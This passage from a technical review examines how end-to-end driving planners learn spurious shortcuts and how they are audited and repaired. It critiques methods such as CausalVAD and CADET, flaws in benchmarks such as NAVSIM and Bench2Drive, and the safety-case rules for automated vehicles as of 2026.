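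|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Flagged as spurious |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Flagged as spurious |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Not flagged |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Protected by the gate |

The audit of SparseDrive would include a pedestrian detected with confidence just above the 0.25 cut-off, but the class weight would have to be 2.4 for the pedestrian's prior to reach the gate at 0.6. Guo and colleagues say the gate guarantees that the audit never flags a physically plausible object. This holds only if "plausible" means a prior of at least 0.6, yet a person directly ahead is a plausible cause even when barely visible in the camera image.

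This is partly fixable. An audit could calculate whether an object would matter if it were there, and report the detector's confidence separately. Engineers could also add rules for lights, signs, crossings and emergency vehicles. The prior would then contain traffic law as well as physics, and someone would have to keep the list of rules complete.

### Writing the assumptions down as a graph

A causal graph can hold a wider range of outside knowledge. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, use one to measure how the conditions under which a camera takes an image affect a network's accuracy. Experts list the relevant factors, such as lighting, exposure time and sensor sensitivity, and draw an arrow wherever one affects another. The target is

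effect of V = E[ M | do(V = new) ] − E[ M | do(V = old) ]

where V is one factor and M is a performance measure, such as whether the network's answer is correct. The graph determines whether observed data can give this effect and which other factors, w, need adjustment. A statistical model μ then learns to predict M from w and V, and the audit averages the difference over n images:

estimated effect = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ μ(wᵢ, new) − μ(wᵢ, old) ]

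Drenkow and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated graphs, each with five kinds of image damage that could influence one another. They made 50,000 images per graph and audited three image classifiers. Because they controlled the damage, they could set each factor by hand and measure its true effect. The audit's estimates were off by less than 1 percentage point on average, roughly a sixth of the average effect of about 5 points.

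The audit was then given incorrect graphs. Adding up to four false arrows increased the average error by at most 0.04 points, and deleting up to four real ones increased it by at most 0.44. Missing arrows should matter more because they may cause the audit to miss a confounder, while a false arrow often only adds an unnecessary adjustment. Graphs of this kind have only about five arrows on average, so the small increase in error after deleting four suggests that confounding was mild in these simulations, though it may be stronger on real roads.

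This experiment changed the arrows in the causal graph but kept all the factors, so it doesn't show what happens when the experts overlook a confounder. The method also hasn't been shown to work on driving planners. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated images because public datasets rarely record enough about how each picture was taken. An audit of the mailbox example would need logs of mailboxes, road types and anything else that accompanies mailboxes and affects the plan.

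### Who can check each assumption

None of these approaches separates causes from correlates using driving data alone. They differ in what they add to the data and in how easily someone outside the development team could find a mistake in what they add.

| Approach | Added assumption | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance training | Environments change the shortcuts but not the expert's rules | Data-collection teams, for shortcuts they think to look for |
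| CausalVAD | Prototypes capture the context, and its effect adds on | Developers, by testing the finished planner, since the prototypes have no labels |
| CADET | Only objects that could get in the way should matter, and the detector describes them correctly | Road-safety experts for the rule, and perception engineers for the detector |
| Causal-graph audit | The graph and the logs include every important common cause | Experts on roads, cameras and driver behaviour |

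CADET's assumption is wrong in some ordinary traffic situations, but a driving instructor could read the rule and point out that it omits red lights. Nobody could find a comparable mistake just by reading CausalVAD's prototypes. Finding one would require changing something in a scene, seeing whether the planner responds, and knowing whether it should respond to that change.

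## Do the tests measure what a planner relies on?

Tang et al. and Guo et al. both ran tests of this kind and report that their methods did well. The strength of this evidence depends on the scores they used, because a planner can do well on many driving tests for reasons unrelated to causal robustness.

### Scoring well without seeing the traffic

L2 error is the best-known example. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li and colleagues trained a small network called Ego-MLP on the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command, without camera images. They compared it with VAD-Base, the larger version of VAD, on nuScenes, and then blanked VAD-Base's camera images or set its speed input to zero.

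| Planner | Change to the input | L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | none (it has no cameras) | 0.35 | 0.37% |
| VAD-Base with ego status | none | 0.37 | 0.33% |
| VAD-Base with ego status | cameras blank | 0.46 | 0.54% |
| VAD-Base with ego status | speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% |
| VAD-Base without ego status | none | 1.25 | 1.09% |
| VAD-Base without ego status | cameras blank | 4.33 | 7.63% |

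With blank cameras, VAD-Base could no longer detect anything, but its error rose by only 9 centimetres. The error of the version without ego status more than tripled. That version also has the higher L2 error in normal use, so ranking the two by L2 error favours the one that relies less on what its cameras show.

Li and colleagues also measured how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. VAD-Base did best on this measure when its speed input was set to zero (1.23%, compared with 2.47% normally), because a car that plans to stand still doesn't cross the edge.

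NAVSIM's designers tried to stop planners from scoring well on ego status alone by removing easy scenes and simulating the outcome of each plan. A small network given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, while the best camera-based planners score over 93. But in *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found that a planner can still score well without seeing the traffic. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored image features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features contain the road layout and some indication of how busy the place usually is, but not which cars are there now or whether the light is red.

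| Input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and ego status | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| Memories and ego status | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 9.5% |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 2.4% |

Driving from memory lowered the score by only 2.6 points on NAVSIM v1, where the planner makes a single four-second plan. When the planner correctly stopped at a crosswalk or red light, the human driver had usually already begun to brake, and this was visible in the ego status. The planner also drove more cautiously in places where traffic is usually dense. NAVSIM v2 adds synthetic follow-up views and reactive traffic, but the gap stayed small. On Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill and the planner has to keep driving, the driving score fell by more than 40%.

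These results show that responding to traffic can add little to a planner's NAVSIM score, not that camera-based planners ignore traffic. CausalVAD scored 87.2 on NAVSIM and VAD-tiny scored 80.5, both lower than the planner that drove from memory. CausalVAD's gain over VAD-tiny could therefore come entirely from better perception of the road layout. Its lead on Bench2Drive (49.83 compared with 42.73) is better evidence that it handles other road users well.

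Closed-loop tests don't always require a response to traffic either. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the routes used were mostly straight, and the memory planner scored 32.2 and the camera-based one 36.4. The gap was much wider (28.1 compared with 53.8) on RealEngine's safety tests, which insert extra road users into reconstructed scenes, though there were only 21 of them. Even on Bench2Drive, the memory planner completed all five routes where a vehicle merges onto a highway, because it always slowed down at the merge. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of Bench2Drive's protocol, also cites evidence that planners given a target point on their route learn to steer towards it as a shortcut.

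### A fault in the scoring software

Scoring software can fail too. NAVSIM v2 has a forgiveness rule for cases where the human driver had a good reason to break a rule, such as crossing a lane line to pass a parked truck. For each check, such as staying on the road, the planner's score is

score = 1 if the human's path fails the check, and the planner's own result otherwise

Before making these checks, the software estimates the speeds along each path and simulates a car driving it. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that this estimate becomes unstable with certain versions of the numerical libraries. In one case it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s when the correct value was about 12.5 m/s. Simulated cars ended up kilometres off the road, including the one following the human's path. Because that car failed the road and lane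 checks in almost every scene, the forgiveness rule counted every planner as passing them.

They used two planners that receive no information about other road users to expose the problem. One, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead, and the other follows the route. The last column shows the scores when the software calculates speeds directly from the positions along each path.

| Planner | Score with the fault | Score with stable speeds |
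|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Route follower that ignores traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human's recorded path | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive (learned) | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 67.1 | 86.2 |

With the fault, both blind planners scored higher than the human. The collision checks still worked, but there is little for a simulated car to hit when it is several kilometres off the road. Turning off the forgiveness rule without fixing the speeds reduced the scores of the human, PDM-Closed and Ignore-All to almost zero, so the false ranking depended on both the fault and the rule.

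It isn't clear how many published results this affects. Wei and colleagues audited one software configuration on one type of machine, and papers rarely list the library versions they used. One public set of plans with a published score of 41.7 scored 41.74 in a healthy configuration and 0.0 in the faulty one, so at least that published result seems sound. CausalVAD's score uses the NAVSIM v1 formula, which the audit did not cover.

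L2 error would have revealed this fault. In scenes with a car close ahead, Ignore-All's path was on average 7.63 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.54 metres for a learned planner called LTFv6. L2 error is useful as a second check, despite its weaknesses.

### CausalVAD's test with false speeds

Tang and colleagues tested reliance on ego status by giving trained planners a false speed and leaving the other inputs unchanged. Error should rise less for a planner that relies less on its speed input. In the table, growth is a planner's error at the false speed divided by its error at the true speed.

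| Speed given | VAD-tiny, L2 error (m) | Growth | CausalVAD, L2 error (m) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.74 | – | 0.54 | – |
| Zero | 6.94 | 9.4× | 4.80 | 8.9× |
| Half | 3.80 | 5.1× | 2.84 | 5.3× |
| One and a half times | 4.08 | 5.5× | 3.26 | 6.0× |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 24.7× | 6.01 | 11.1× |

CausalVAD's error rises by fewer metres than VAD-tiny's in every row. With speed set to zero, it rises by 4.26 metres, compared with 6.20 for VAD-tiny. The percentage increases are about the same for both planners except at 100 m/s, though CausalVAD's is slightly larger at half and one and a half times the true speed.

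The increase in error in metres is a fairer comparison than the ratio. If a false speed moved both planners' paths by 4 metres, the planner with the smaller initial error would have the larger ratio, although speed had the same influence on both. Measured in metres, false speeds affect CausalVAD 19% to 31% less than VAD-tiny, excluding the unrealistic 100 m/s. This improvement is worthwhile, but most of the dependence remains. An even better measure would be the distance between each planner's paths at the false and true speeds, which doesn't depend on the human's path.

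Tang and colleagues describe their VAD-tiny baseline as having no ego-status inputs, but a false speed couldn't change its plan if it had none. The likely explanation is that VAD's bird's-eye-view encoder also takes in ego status, the early mixing that AdaptiveAD was built to avoid. Li and colleagues point out that designers usually state whether the planning stage receives ego status but overlook this earlier input. Removing ego status from VAD-Base's encoder raised L2 error from 0.72 to 1.25 metres. VAD-tiny's encoder probably receives ego status too, though Tang and colleagues don't say where they inserted the false speed.

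A false speed that enters through the encoder could make the planner misplace other cars, and so worsen the plan even if the planning stage made no direct use of speed. Li and colleagues could rule this out for VAD-Base because its detection score didn't change when they changed its speed. Tang and colleagues give no detection scores for this test. When its speed was zero, VAD-Base planned almost no movement and had an error of 6.16 metres. VAD-tiny's error of 6.94 metres is therefore worse than standing still, which suggests that the false speed did more than shorten its plan.

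The rationale for the test is also confusing. Tang and colleagues write that a valid causal model should become less certain or make larger errors when the speed it is given contradicts the other evidence of the car's motion, but they then treat CausalVAD's smaller errors as confirmation that it is a valid causal model.

In closed-loop driving, CausalVAD's greater robustness to false speeds largely disappears. On Bench2Drive, false speeds lower its score and VAD-tiny's by about the same number of points. CausalVAD leads by 7.1 points when the planners are given the true speed, 6.0 when given zero, 5.9 when given half the true speed and 7.2 when given one and a half times the true speed.

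### A stability score that can't fail

Guo and colleagues faced a different problem when they measured whether a planner improves after a repair that deletes the queries CADET flags. They use two main scores:

stability = 1 − average distance( plan , plan after a change to irrelevant objects )

response = share of cases in which the plan moves the right way when a real cause changes

The distance is on a normalised scale, and a typical real cause would be a car ahead that starts braking.

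The difficulty is deciding which objects are irrelevant. The obvious method is to delete every object with a physics prior below 0.2. Now suppose the repair deletes exactly the same set of objects, P. The test then has nothing left to delete:

f( (Q without P) without P ) = f( Q without P )

The distance is zero and the stability score is 1.00, whatever the planner does. If the prior wrongly gave a pedestrian a value of 0, the repair would delete the pedestrian and still score 1.00. Guo and colleagues identified this flaw themselves. A repair of this kind scored exactly 1.00 on all four of their artificial planners.

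They replaced the test with two others. The ground-truth test deletes stationary objects that SpurGen, their synthetic benchmark, placed well clear of the lane. The insertion test adds an object clear of the lane, then compares the repaired planner's paths with and without it.

| Repair | Stability, original test | Stability, ground-truth test | Stability, insertion test | Response | Objects deleted |
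|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Delete all objects with a low prior | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Delete the objects CADET flags | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.69 | 13% |
| Delete all influential objects | 0.98 | not given | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |

The response score is necessary because deleting all influential objects, as in the last row, makes the plan stable but also removes the cars the planner should respond to.

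The new tests remove the guaranteed score of 1.00, but they aren't independent of the prior. The ground-truth test selects objects that are clear of the lane, and overlap with the lane is one of the prior's main ingredients, although Guo and colleagues say the test and the prior have no factor in common. A repair can also pass the insertion test just by deleting objects, which they say no repair can do. Deleting two thirds of the scene scores 0.993 on that test, higher than CADET's 0.969, because it removes the inserted object as well.

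Only scenes where the prior misses a real cause, such as a red light or a pedestrian waiting to cross, would expose a repair that deletes everything with a low prior. SpurGen has few such scenes. The prior occasionally misses a slow, distant vehicle about to cut in, but it recognises most real causes, so the repair looks harmless.

Real recordings have no labels for irrelevant objects, so Guo and colleagues had to use the original test on SparseDrive. Stability rose from 0.887 to 0.896 after the repair, but they acknowledge that this test overstates the effect. The repair has already deleted some of the objects that the test would delete, so some of the gain is automatic. The 0.009 increase is therefore very weak evidence that SparseDrive became more robust.

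### Would the same objects matter in a second run?

A test should also give similar results when repeated. Panda and colleagues ran their object-removal audit of Alpamayo 1 three times with different random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same influence rank. Of the objects ranked in the top three, 39.7% stayed there.

The rankings repeat poorly, but they aren't pure noise. If they were random, with about 15 objects per scene, an object would get the same rank in all three runs about 0.4% of the time, and an object in the top three in one run would stay there in the other two about 4% of the time. The rankings are still too inconsistent to show which object mattered most in a particular scene. Averages over many objects, such as the finding that traffic lights outrank cars, are more reliable.

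Panda and colleagues suggest that Alpamayo takes its cues from several objects at once, and removing one of two cars that block the same turn would indeed leave the plan unchanged. Sampling noise could also reorder the objects. If the audit averages K paths for each image, and each waypoint varies with a standard deviation of s metres in each direction, two such averages from the *same* image will differ by about

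s · √(π / K)

With s = 0.5 and K = 16 (invented values), this is 0.22 metres, compared with an average measured shift of 0.348 metres when a car is removed. Averaging over more cars wouldn't remove this noise, because distances are never negative, so they can't cancel out. Using the same random seed for both images may reduce it.

The remedy is to measure a noise floor, which is how much the planner's output shifts when nothing relevant has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured it by reordering PlanT 2.0's list of objects, and Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Panda and colleagues report no equivalent for unedited images. Editing an image can itself move the plan, especially when the edited object is as large as a bus, so an image audit also needs a placebo edit, such as repainting a patch of empty road the same size as the object.

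Even with a noise floor, the shifts could be misinterpreted. The top-ranked object's shift was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average in 70.5% of scenes, and 2.43 standard deviations above it on average. Panda and colleagues take this to mean that one object typically has a disproportionate influence. But picking the largest of 15 shifts would account for most of this gap if the shifts followed an exponential distribution, because the largest would then be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

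One of their internal measurements also seems to have failed. They compared the vision encoder's features before and after each removal using 1 minus the cosine similarity, and got values of around −0.0000001. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the true value can't be negative, and a number this small is typical of rounding error. The measurement therefore showed no change where an object had been removed, and it doesn't support their conclusion that the edited region is more consistent with itself than the original was. Features in later parts of the network did change, so the fault is probably in the measurement. Trying it first on two completely different images would have shown whether it worked.

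### What a sound test needs

- **A blind baseline.** A planner that can't see other road users should score badly on any test of how planners respond to them.
- **The planner's own plan as the reference.** The test should report how far the plan moves in metres, and whether detection changed too.
- **A noise floor and a placebo edit.** Both should use the same planner and the same scenes as the real test.
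- **Independent test objects.** The rule that selects them should differ from the one the repair uses, and some scenes should be ones where the repair's rule is wrong.
- **Stability and response together.** Either score alone can reward a planner that drives badly.
- **Repetition.** Results should hold across several random seeds, and then in closed-loop driving among road users whose behaviour the planner can't guess from the location or its own speed.

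## Where to repair a shortcut, and what each approach requires

Suppose a valid test shows that a planner slows down for parked vans well clear of its path. Engineers can retrain the planner, or leave its weights unchanged and hide the vans from its planning stage while it drives. The table compares these repairs with the audits that find such faults.

| Approach | What it reveals | What it misses | Access needed | Computing cost | Who could do it |
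|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking suspect inputs in training (PlanTF) | Nothing by itself | Shortcuts nobody suspected | Training data and weights | About one ordinary training run | The developer |
| Causal training (CausalVAD) | Nothing by itself | Contexts missing from its dictionary, including the car's own motion | Training data, weights and queries | 60 epochs on eight RTX 3090 cards, plus a trained VAD for the dictionary; 6 ms more per frame | The developer |
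| Query audit (CADET) | Which detected objects the plan depends on | Anything without a query | Weights and queries, but no training data | About 50 extra runs of the planning stage per frame, on one 16 GB card | The developer, or a laboratory that has the model |
| Run-time masking (CADET) | The same as the audit | The same as the audit | The same, inside the car's software | The audit's cost in every frame, plus one more run | The developer |
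| Image edits (CVAA) | Which visible objects the plan depends on | How the situation develops after the planner reacts | Inputs and outputs only | One edited image and several planner runs per object | Anyone who can feed the planner images |

The compute figures for CausalVAD and CADET cover very different amounts of work. Tang and colleagues trained a new planner with 60 passes through the nuScenes training set. It has 124.0 million parameters, compared with 119.3 million for VAD-tiny, and takes 185 milliseconds per frame instead of 179. Guo and colleagues audited an existing planner on 81 frames. An audit that took five minutes on those frames would take about six hours on the full nuScenes validation set, which has 6,019. A university laboratory could run either method at this scale, but retraining takes more computation as the training set grows, and companies train on far more driving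 than nuScenes contains.

For anyone outside the company that built the planner, access is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Guo and colleagues present CADET as a way to audit planners already on the road, but the tester has to replace individual queries and rerun the planning stage. That is possible with SparseDrive because its weights are public. A regulator testing a commercial car would need the manufacturer's cooperation. CADET and CausalVAD also require a planner with separate queries, so neither would work unchanged on a planner like the one from Gagvani and colleagues, which compresses the whole scene into one vector.

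### Hiding objects while the car drives

CADET's repair repeats the audit in every frame and acts on the result.

1. The planner processes the camera images and produces its queries Q and an ordinary plan.
2. The program audits the detected objects and puts those it flags into a set F.
3. It removes all of F at once and runs the planning stage a final time.

The car then follows the last plan:

final plan = f( Q without F, e )

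The weights never change, so the planner still has the shortcut and the program has to start again with the next frame.

Step 2 needs about 50 runs on SparseDrive, one for each object. Guo and colleagues call the overhead negligible because step 3 needs only one extra run, but their audit of 81 frames took minutes. Even if it took only two minutes, that is 1.5 seconds per frame, three times the interval between frames. Running the 50 removals in parallel would shorten this. Guo and colleagues also report a time of 0.025 milliseconds per object, but they measured it on their artificial planners, which are far simpler than SparseDrive.

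They suggest an optional variant that borrows from CausalVAD. Instead of removing a flagged query, the program replaces it with each of K context prototypes in turn and averages the resulting plans:

final plan = (1/K) · Σₖ f( Q with the flagged query replaced by zₖ, e )

This resembles the backdoor adjustment with equal weights. Averaging paths is risky, though, because if half of the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path hits it.

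Guo and colleagues tested the simpler version on SparseDrive and compared it with removing every influential object regardless of its prior.

| Repair | Objects removed per frame | Stability | L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.887 | 0.89 | 0.00% |
| Remove all influential objects | 2.26 | 0.881 | 0.99 | 0.16% |
| Remove the objects CADET flags | 1.63 | 0.896 | 0.96 | 0.08% |

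The gain in stability is tiny and partly automatic. L2 error rose by 8%, though Guo and colleagues describe it as unchanged and conclude that it can't register causal robustness. The removed objects may have carried some useful information, such as how fast traffic was moving, but L2 error is too crude to show whether they did.

The rise in collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08% probably comes from a single colliding waypoint, so it is almost no evidence about whether masking is safe. Under the usual method of averaging over horizons of one, two and three seconds, one such waypoint in the last second of one plan would give a rate of about 0.07% over 81 frames.

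Masking had a much larger effect on the artificial planners. In the scene with the largest change, removing three roadside objects increased the planned travel distance from 23.0 to 35.9 metres. In the insertion test, the audit missed about a fifth of the added objects, nearly always because their influence fell below the threshold. It can also miss a shortcut that relies on many objects, since removing any one of them has little effect. Guo and colleagues plan to add a test for groups of objects.

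### When the hidden object is a real hazard

A false flag in an offline audit wastes some of an engineer's time, but at run time it hides a road user from the planner while the car is moving.

Guo and colleagues reply that the gate protects every physically plausible object, so masking "cannot remove a true cause", but in their own tests the audit occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in. A pedestrian whom the detector barely recognises can also fall below the gate. On SparseDrive, the gate protected only 64 of the 4,016 audited detections, those with a prior of 0.6 or more. The rest were protected only if their scores stayed below the threshold.

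Such an error could delay the planner's response to the vehicle cutting in. The prior rises as the vehicle approaches the lane, so the program will eventually stop hiding it, but by then the planner has less time to react. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres during each half-second of delay. The plan could also alternate between braking and driving on if the score fluctuates around the threshold.

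Even a small error rate would matter because the program flagged SparseDrive's objects so often. At two frames per second, 1.63 removals per frame come to about 11,700 an hour. If 5% were wrong, as on the synthetic benchmark, the program would hide an object by mistake nearly 600 times an hour. Many of these mistakes would involve the same object in successive frames, and most might not matter, but nobody has measured the error rate on real roads.

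Masking can also be dangerous when the audit is right. Suppose a planner brakes too weakly for a slow car ahead but also brakes for a mailbox, and together the two responses slow the vehicle just enough. Hiding the mailbox removes the braking that made up for the weak response to the car. This may have happened in the synthetic tests. Guo and colleagues chose their 35.9-metre example after excluding scenes in which the masked plan would have reached a road user in the lane. They don't say how many scenes they excluded, or whether the original plans would have reached those road users too.

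A partial safeguard would be to check the final plan for collisions against all detected objects, including the hidden ones. This would catch a plan that runs into a hidden vehicle whose movement the software predicts correctly. It would not help when the software fails to predict a vehicle's cut-in, a case the prior already gets wrong.

### What retraining changes

Retraining can remove a shortcut from the planner's weights. The planner then needs no audit while it drives and no program to hide objects from it. CausalVAD takes an extra 6 milliseconds per frame, which is a small delay to accept for this benefit if the method works.

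But the new planner still has to fit recordings that contain the same correlations. If training makes mailboxes useless as a clue to residential streets, the network can lower its loss by using bins and hedges instead, which are also more common there. Retraining can also introduce other kinds of fault. For example, CausalVAD's perception module could misclassify a half-hidden pedestrian whom the old planner recognised.

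Retraining produces a new model, so test results for the old one no longer apply. Developers need to repeat the tests even if average performance improves, because a planner can get better in most scenes and worse in a few dangerous ones. Freezing the perception stages and retraining only the planning stage would reduce the retesting, since detection results would still hold, but it can't fix a shortcut inside perception.

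CausalVAD also doesn't let engineers target a specific fault. If an audit shows that a planner slows down for parked vans, they can't tell which of CausalVAD's unlabelled prototypes to change. Altering the training data is more direct. Roelofs and colleagues moved part of their human-labelled validation data into the training set and deleted road users whom the labellers had judged irrelevant. The retrained forecasting model was more accurate and less sensitive to such deletions. This is encouraging, but the training and test edits were of the same kind, so the model may have learned to cope with deleted road users without losing its other shortcuts.

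### Driving scores with and without causal training

Removing shortcuts should help a planner most when it controls the vehicle. Tang and colleagues tested this in simulation on Bench2Drive, using planners trained only on nuScenes. CausalVAD's driving score was 7 points higher, and its success rate was 19.42%, compared with 14.18% for VAD-tiny.

The success rates differ by 5.2 percentage points, or about 11 or 12 of the 220 routes. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the difference, so it could be due to chance. Both planners drove the same routes, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Tang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

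Planners without causal training do far better. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compiled the scores of many of them and added their own planner, which learns how much weight to give different regions of the scene. The table combines some of these results with those of Tang and colleagues. "Source of training data" means the drivers each planner learned to imitate. Think2Drive is a neural network, PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, and LEAD is a newer simulator expert.

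| Planner | Source of training data | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | Human drivers (nuScenes) | 42.73 | 14.18% |
| CausalVAD | Human drivers (nuScenes) | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| VAD, published result | Think2Drive | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| ORION | Think2Drive | 77.74 | 54.62% |
| HiP-AD | Think2Drive | 86.77 | 69.09% |
| BridgeDrive | PDM-Lite | 87.99 | 74.99% |
| BridgeDrive | LEAD | 96.34 | 89.25% |
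| MOVER | LEAD | 96.52 | 89.85% |

Comparing CausalVAD with the planners in the bottom five rows is unfair to CausalVAD, because they were trained on simulated driving and it wasn't. However, this training didn't visibly help VAD, whose published score is slightly below that of VAD-tiny, which wasn't trained on simulated driving.

One possible reason is that a model can score in this range while responding little to what the cameras show. *Comfortably Stuck* tested a program that ignores all sensors, drives at 5 m/s and steers towards the next target point on the route. The program scored 48.57 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, where VAD scored 52.37.

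Bench2Drive's default controller can also override the planner's steering. It compares the steering angle implied by the planned path with the angle towards the target point, and uses the latter if it is smaller or if the car is tracking its path badly. In some scenarios, the controller overrode the planner in more than half of the frames. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that disabling the override lowered UniAD's score on the ten routes from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. Placing the target points at distances closer to those in the training data then raised VAD's score to 59.32. So a change to the test software improved VAD by about as much as causal training improved VAD-tiny. If CausalVAD and VAD-tiny used the same software, the comparison between them may still be sound, but a gain of 7 points is small enough to depend on such settings.

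The table shows that a planner can get a high driving score without explicit causal training, and that causal training alone doesn't produce a high score. We can't tell from the table whether planners with fewer shortcuts drive better, because nobody has measured how much its strongest planners rely on shortcuts. Those planners may have many shortcuts that happen to work in CARLA, where there are only a few kinds of obstacles.

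Changing BridgeDrive's expert from PDM-Lite to LEAD raised its driving score by 8 points and may also have removed some shortcuts without any backdoor adjustment. LEAD was designed to reduce the mismatch between what the expert knows and what the learner can observe. If an expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the learner's cameras, the learner can only imitate the braking by using something visible that correlates with it. Demonstrations without such cases give the learner less reason to rely on these correlations.

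### Auditing SparseDrive before and after retraining

Auditing the same planner with and without causal training would test that training directly. Tang and colleagues have added CausalVAD's modules to SparseDrive, and Guo and colleagues have audited SparseDrive, but nobody appears to have published the comparison. The closest precedent is from Roelofs and colleagues, who repeated the same deletion test after retraining, but on forecasting models rather than planners.

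Guo and colleagues left CausalVAD out of their experiments because it retrains the planner, so it can't run as a flagging method on a frozen one. That is a good reason not to compare it with their method as an audit, but one can still audit a planner trained with CausalVAD. Their list of future work includes using audit results to guide retraining.

The experiment could run as follows.

1. Train three versions of SparseDrive on the same data: an ordinary one, one with CausalVAD's modules, and one with the same modules but a dictionary of random vectors.
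2. Choose the test objects from nuScenes' human-made labels and calculate their priors from the labelled positions and speeds. Otherwise, differences between the versions' detectors would change which objects count as irrelevant.
3. Remove the query for each object and record how far the plan moves in metres, with the planner's memory of past frames switched on.
4. Apply run-time masking to the ordinary version, to compare that repair with retraining on the same scenes.

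Step 3 uses metres because CADET's normal influence score would not show a uniform improvement. Suppose that removing the car ahead moves the ordinary planner's path by 2 metres and removing a parked van moves it by 1 metre. If retraining halves both shifts, the van's influence score stays at 0.5, although its effect on the path falls from 1 metre to 50 centimetres.

Each version also needs several training runs. In all three pairs of runs, MOVER outscored a control that weighted every region equally. The average difference was 0.60 points, but Li, Jiang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.47 to 1.67. Five pairs with the same average and spread would have narrowed the interval to about 0.07 to 1.13. The number of runs needed for this audit would depend on how much the shifts in the plan vary from run to run.

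The results for the version with CausalVAD's modules could then distinguish between several explanations.

| Shift from irrelevant objects | Shift from real causes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | About the same | The modules removed shortcuts |
| Smaller | Smaller | The planner responds less to everything, perhaps because it relies more on its own speed |
| About the same | About the same | Any gain in L2 error came from something else, such as better perception |

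If the version with random vectors improves just as much, the benefit comes from the extra layers and not from the contexts in the dictionary.

The average shift from irrelevant objects may be a poor measure here, because it is already small in SparseDrive. A more useful measure would be the share of frames in which removing an irrelevant object moves the last waypoint by more than, say, half a metre. The audit would also have to cover map elements, which CausalVAD's interaction module changes but CADET's audit did not. A tester could hide a pedestrian crossing with nobody near it and measure how much the planned speed changes.

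All of this is still open-loop. SparseDriveV2 would be a better choice than VAD for a closed-loop version. *Comfortably Stuck* measured its score at 87.17 across all 220 Bench2Drive routes, so fewer unrelated failures would obscure the effect of a shortcut. Engineers could train it with and without CausalVAD's modules, park vans beside the routes but clear of the lane, and compare how often each version brakes for them.

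## Combining training and audit evidence in a safety case

Even if an audit shows that retraining has reduced a planner's reliance on a shortcut, someone still has to decide whether the planner is fit to carry passengers. Developers increasingly justify this decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. Reviewers can reject the argument if they find a claim with weak evidence or a risk that no claim covers.

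### Standards and rules in December 2026

Three industry standards are relevant to learned planners. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a system that has no broken parts but can't handle a situation. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, the features of a situation that set off hazardous behaviour, and argue that the risk from undiscovered ones is low. A mailbox that makes a planner brake would be a triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, testing and monitoring after release. UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain, including evidence on machine learning and an independent assessment. These standards mostly set goals and leave the choice of tests to developers, who could use counterfactual tests to meet them.

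Governments are also adopting safety cases. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Under both, manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

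Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

National rules are at different stages:

- The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Inside Global Tech expects it to adopt the UN regulation as well.
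- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. In 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.
- China told a UN working party in January that its national regulation builds on the draft template and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).
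- The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't have to submit it routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported.

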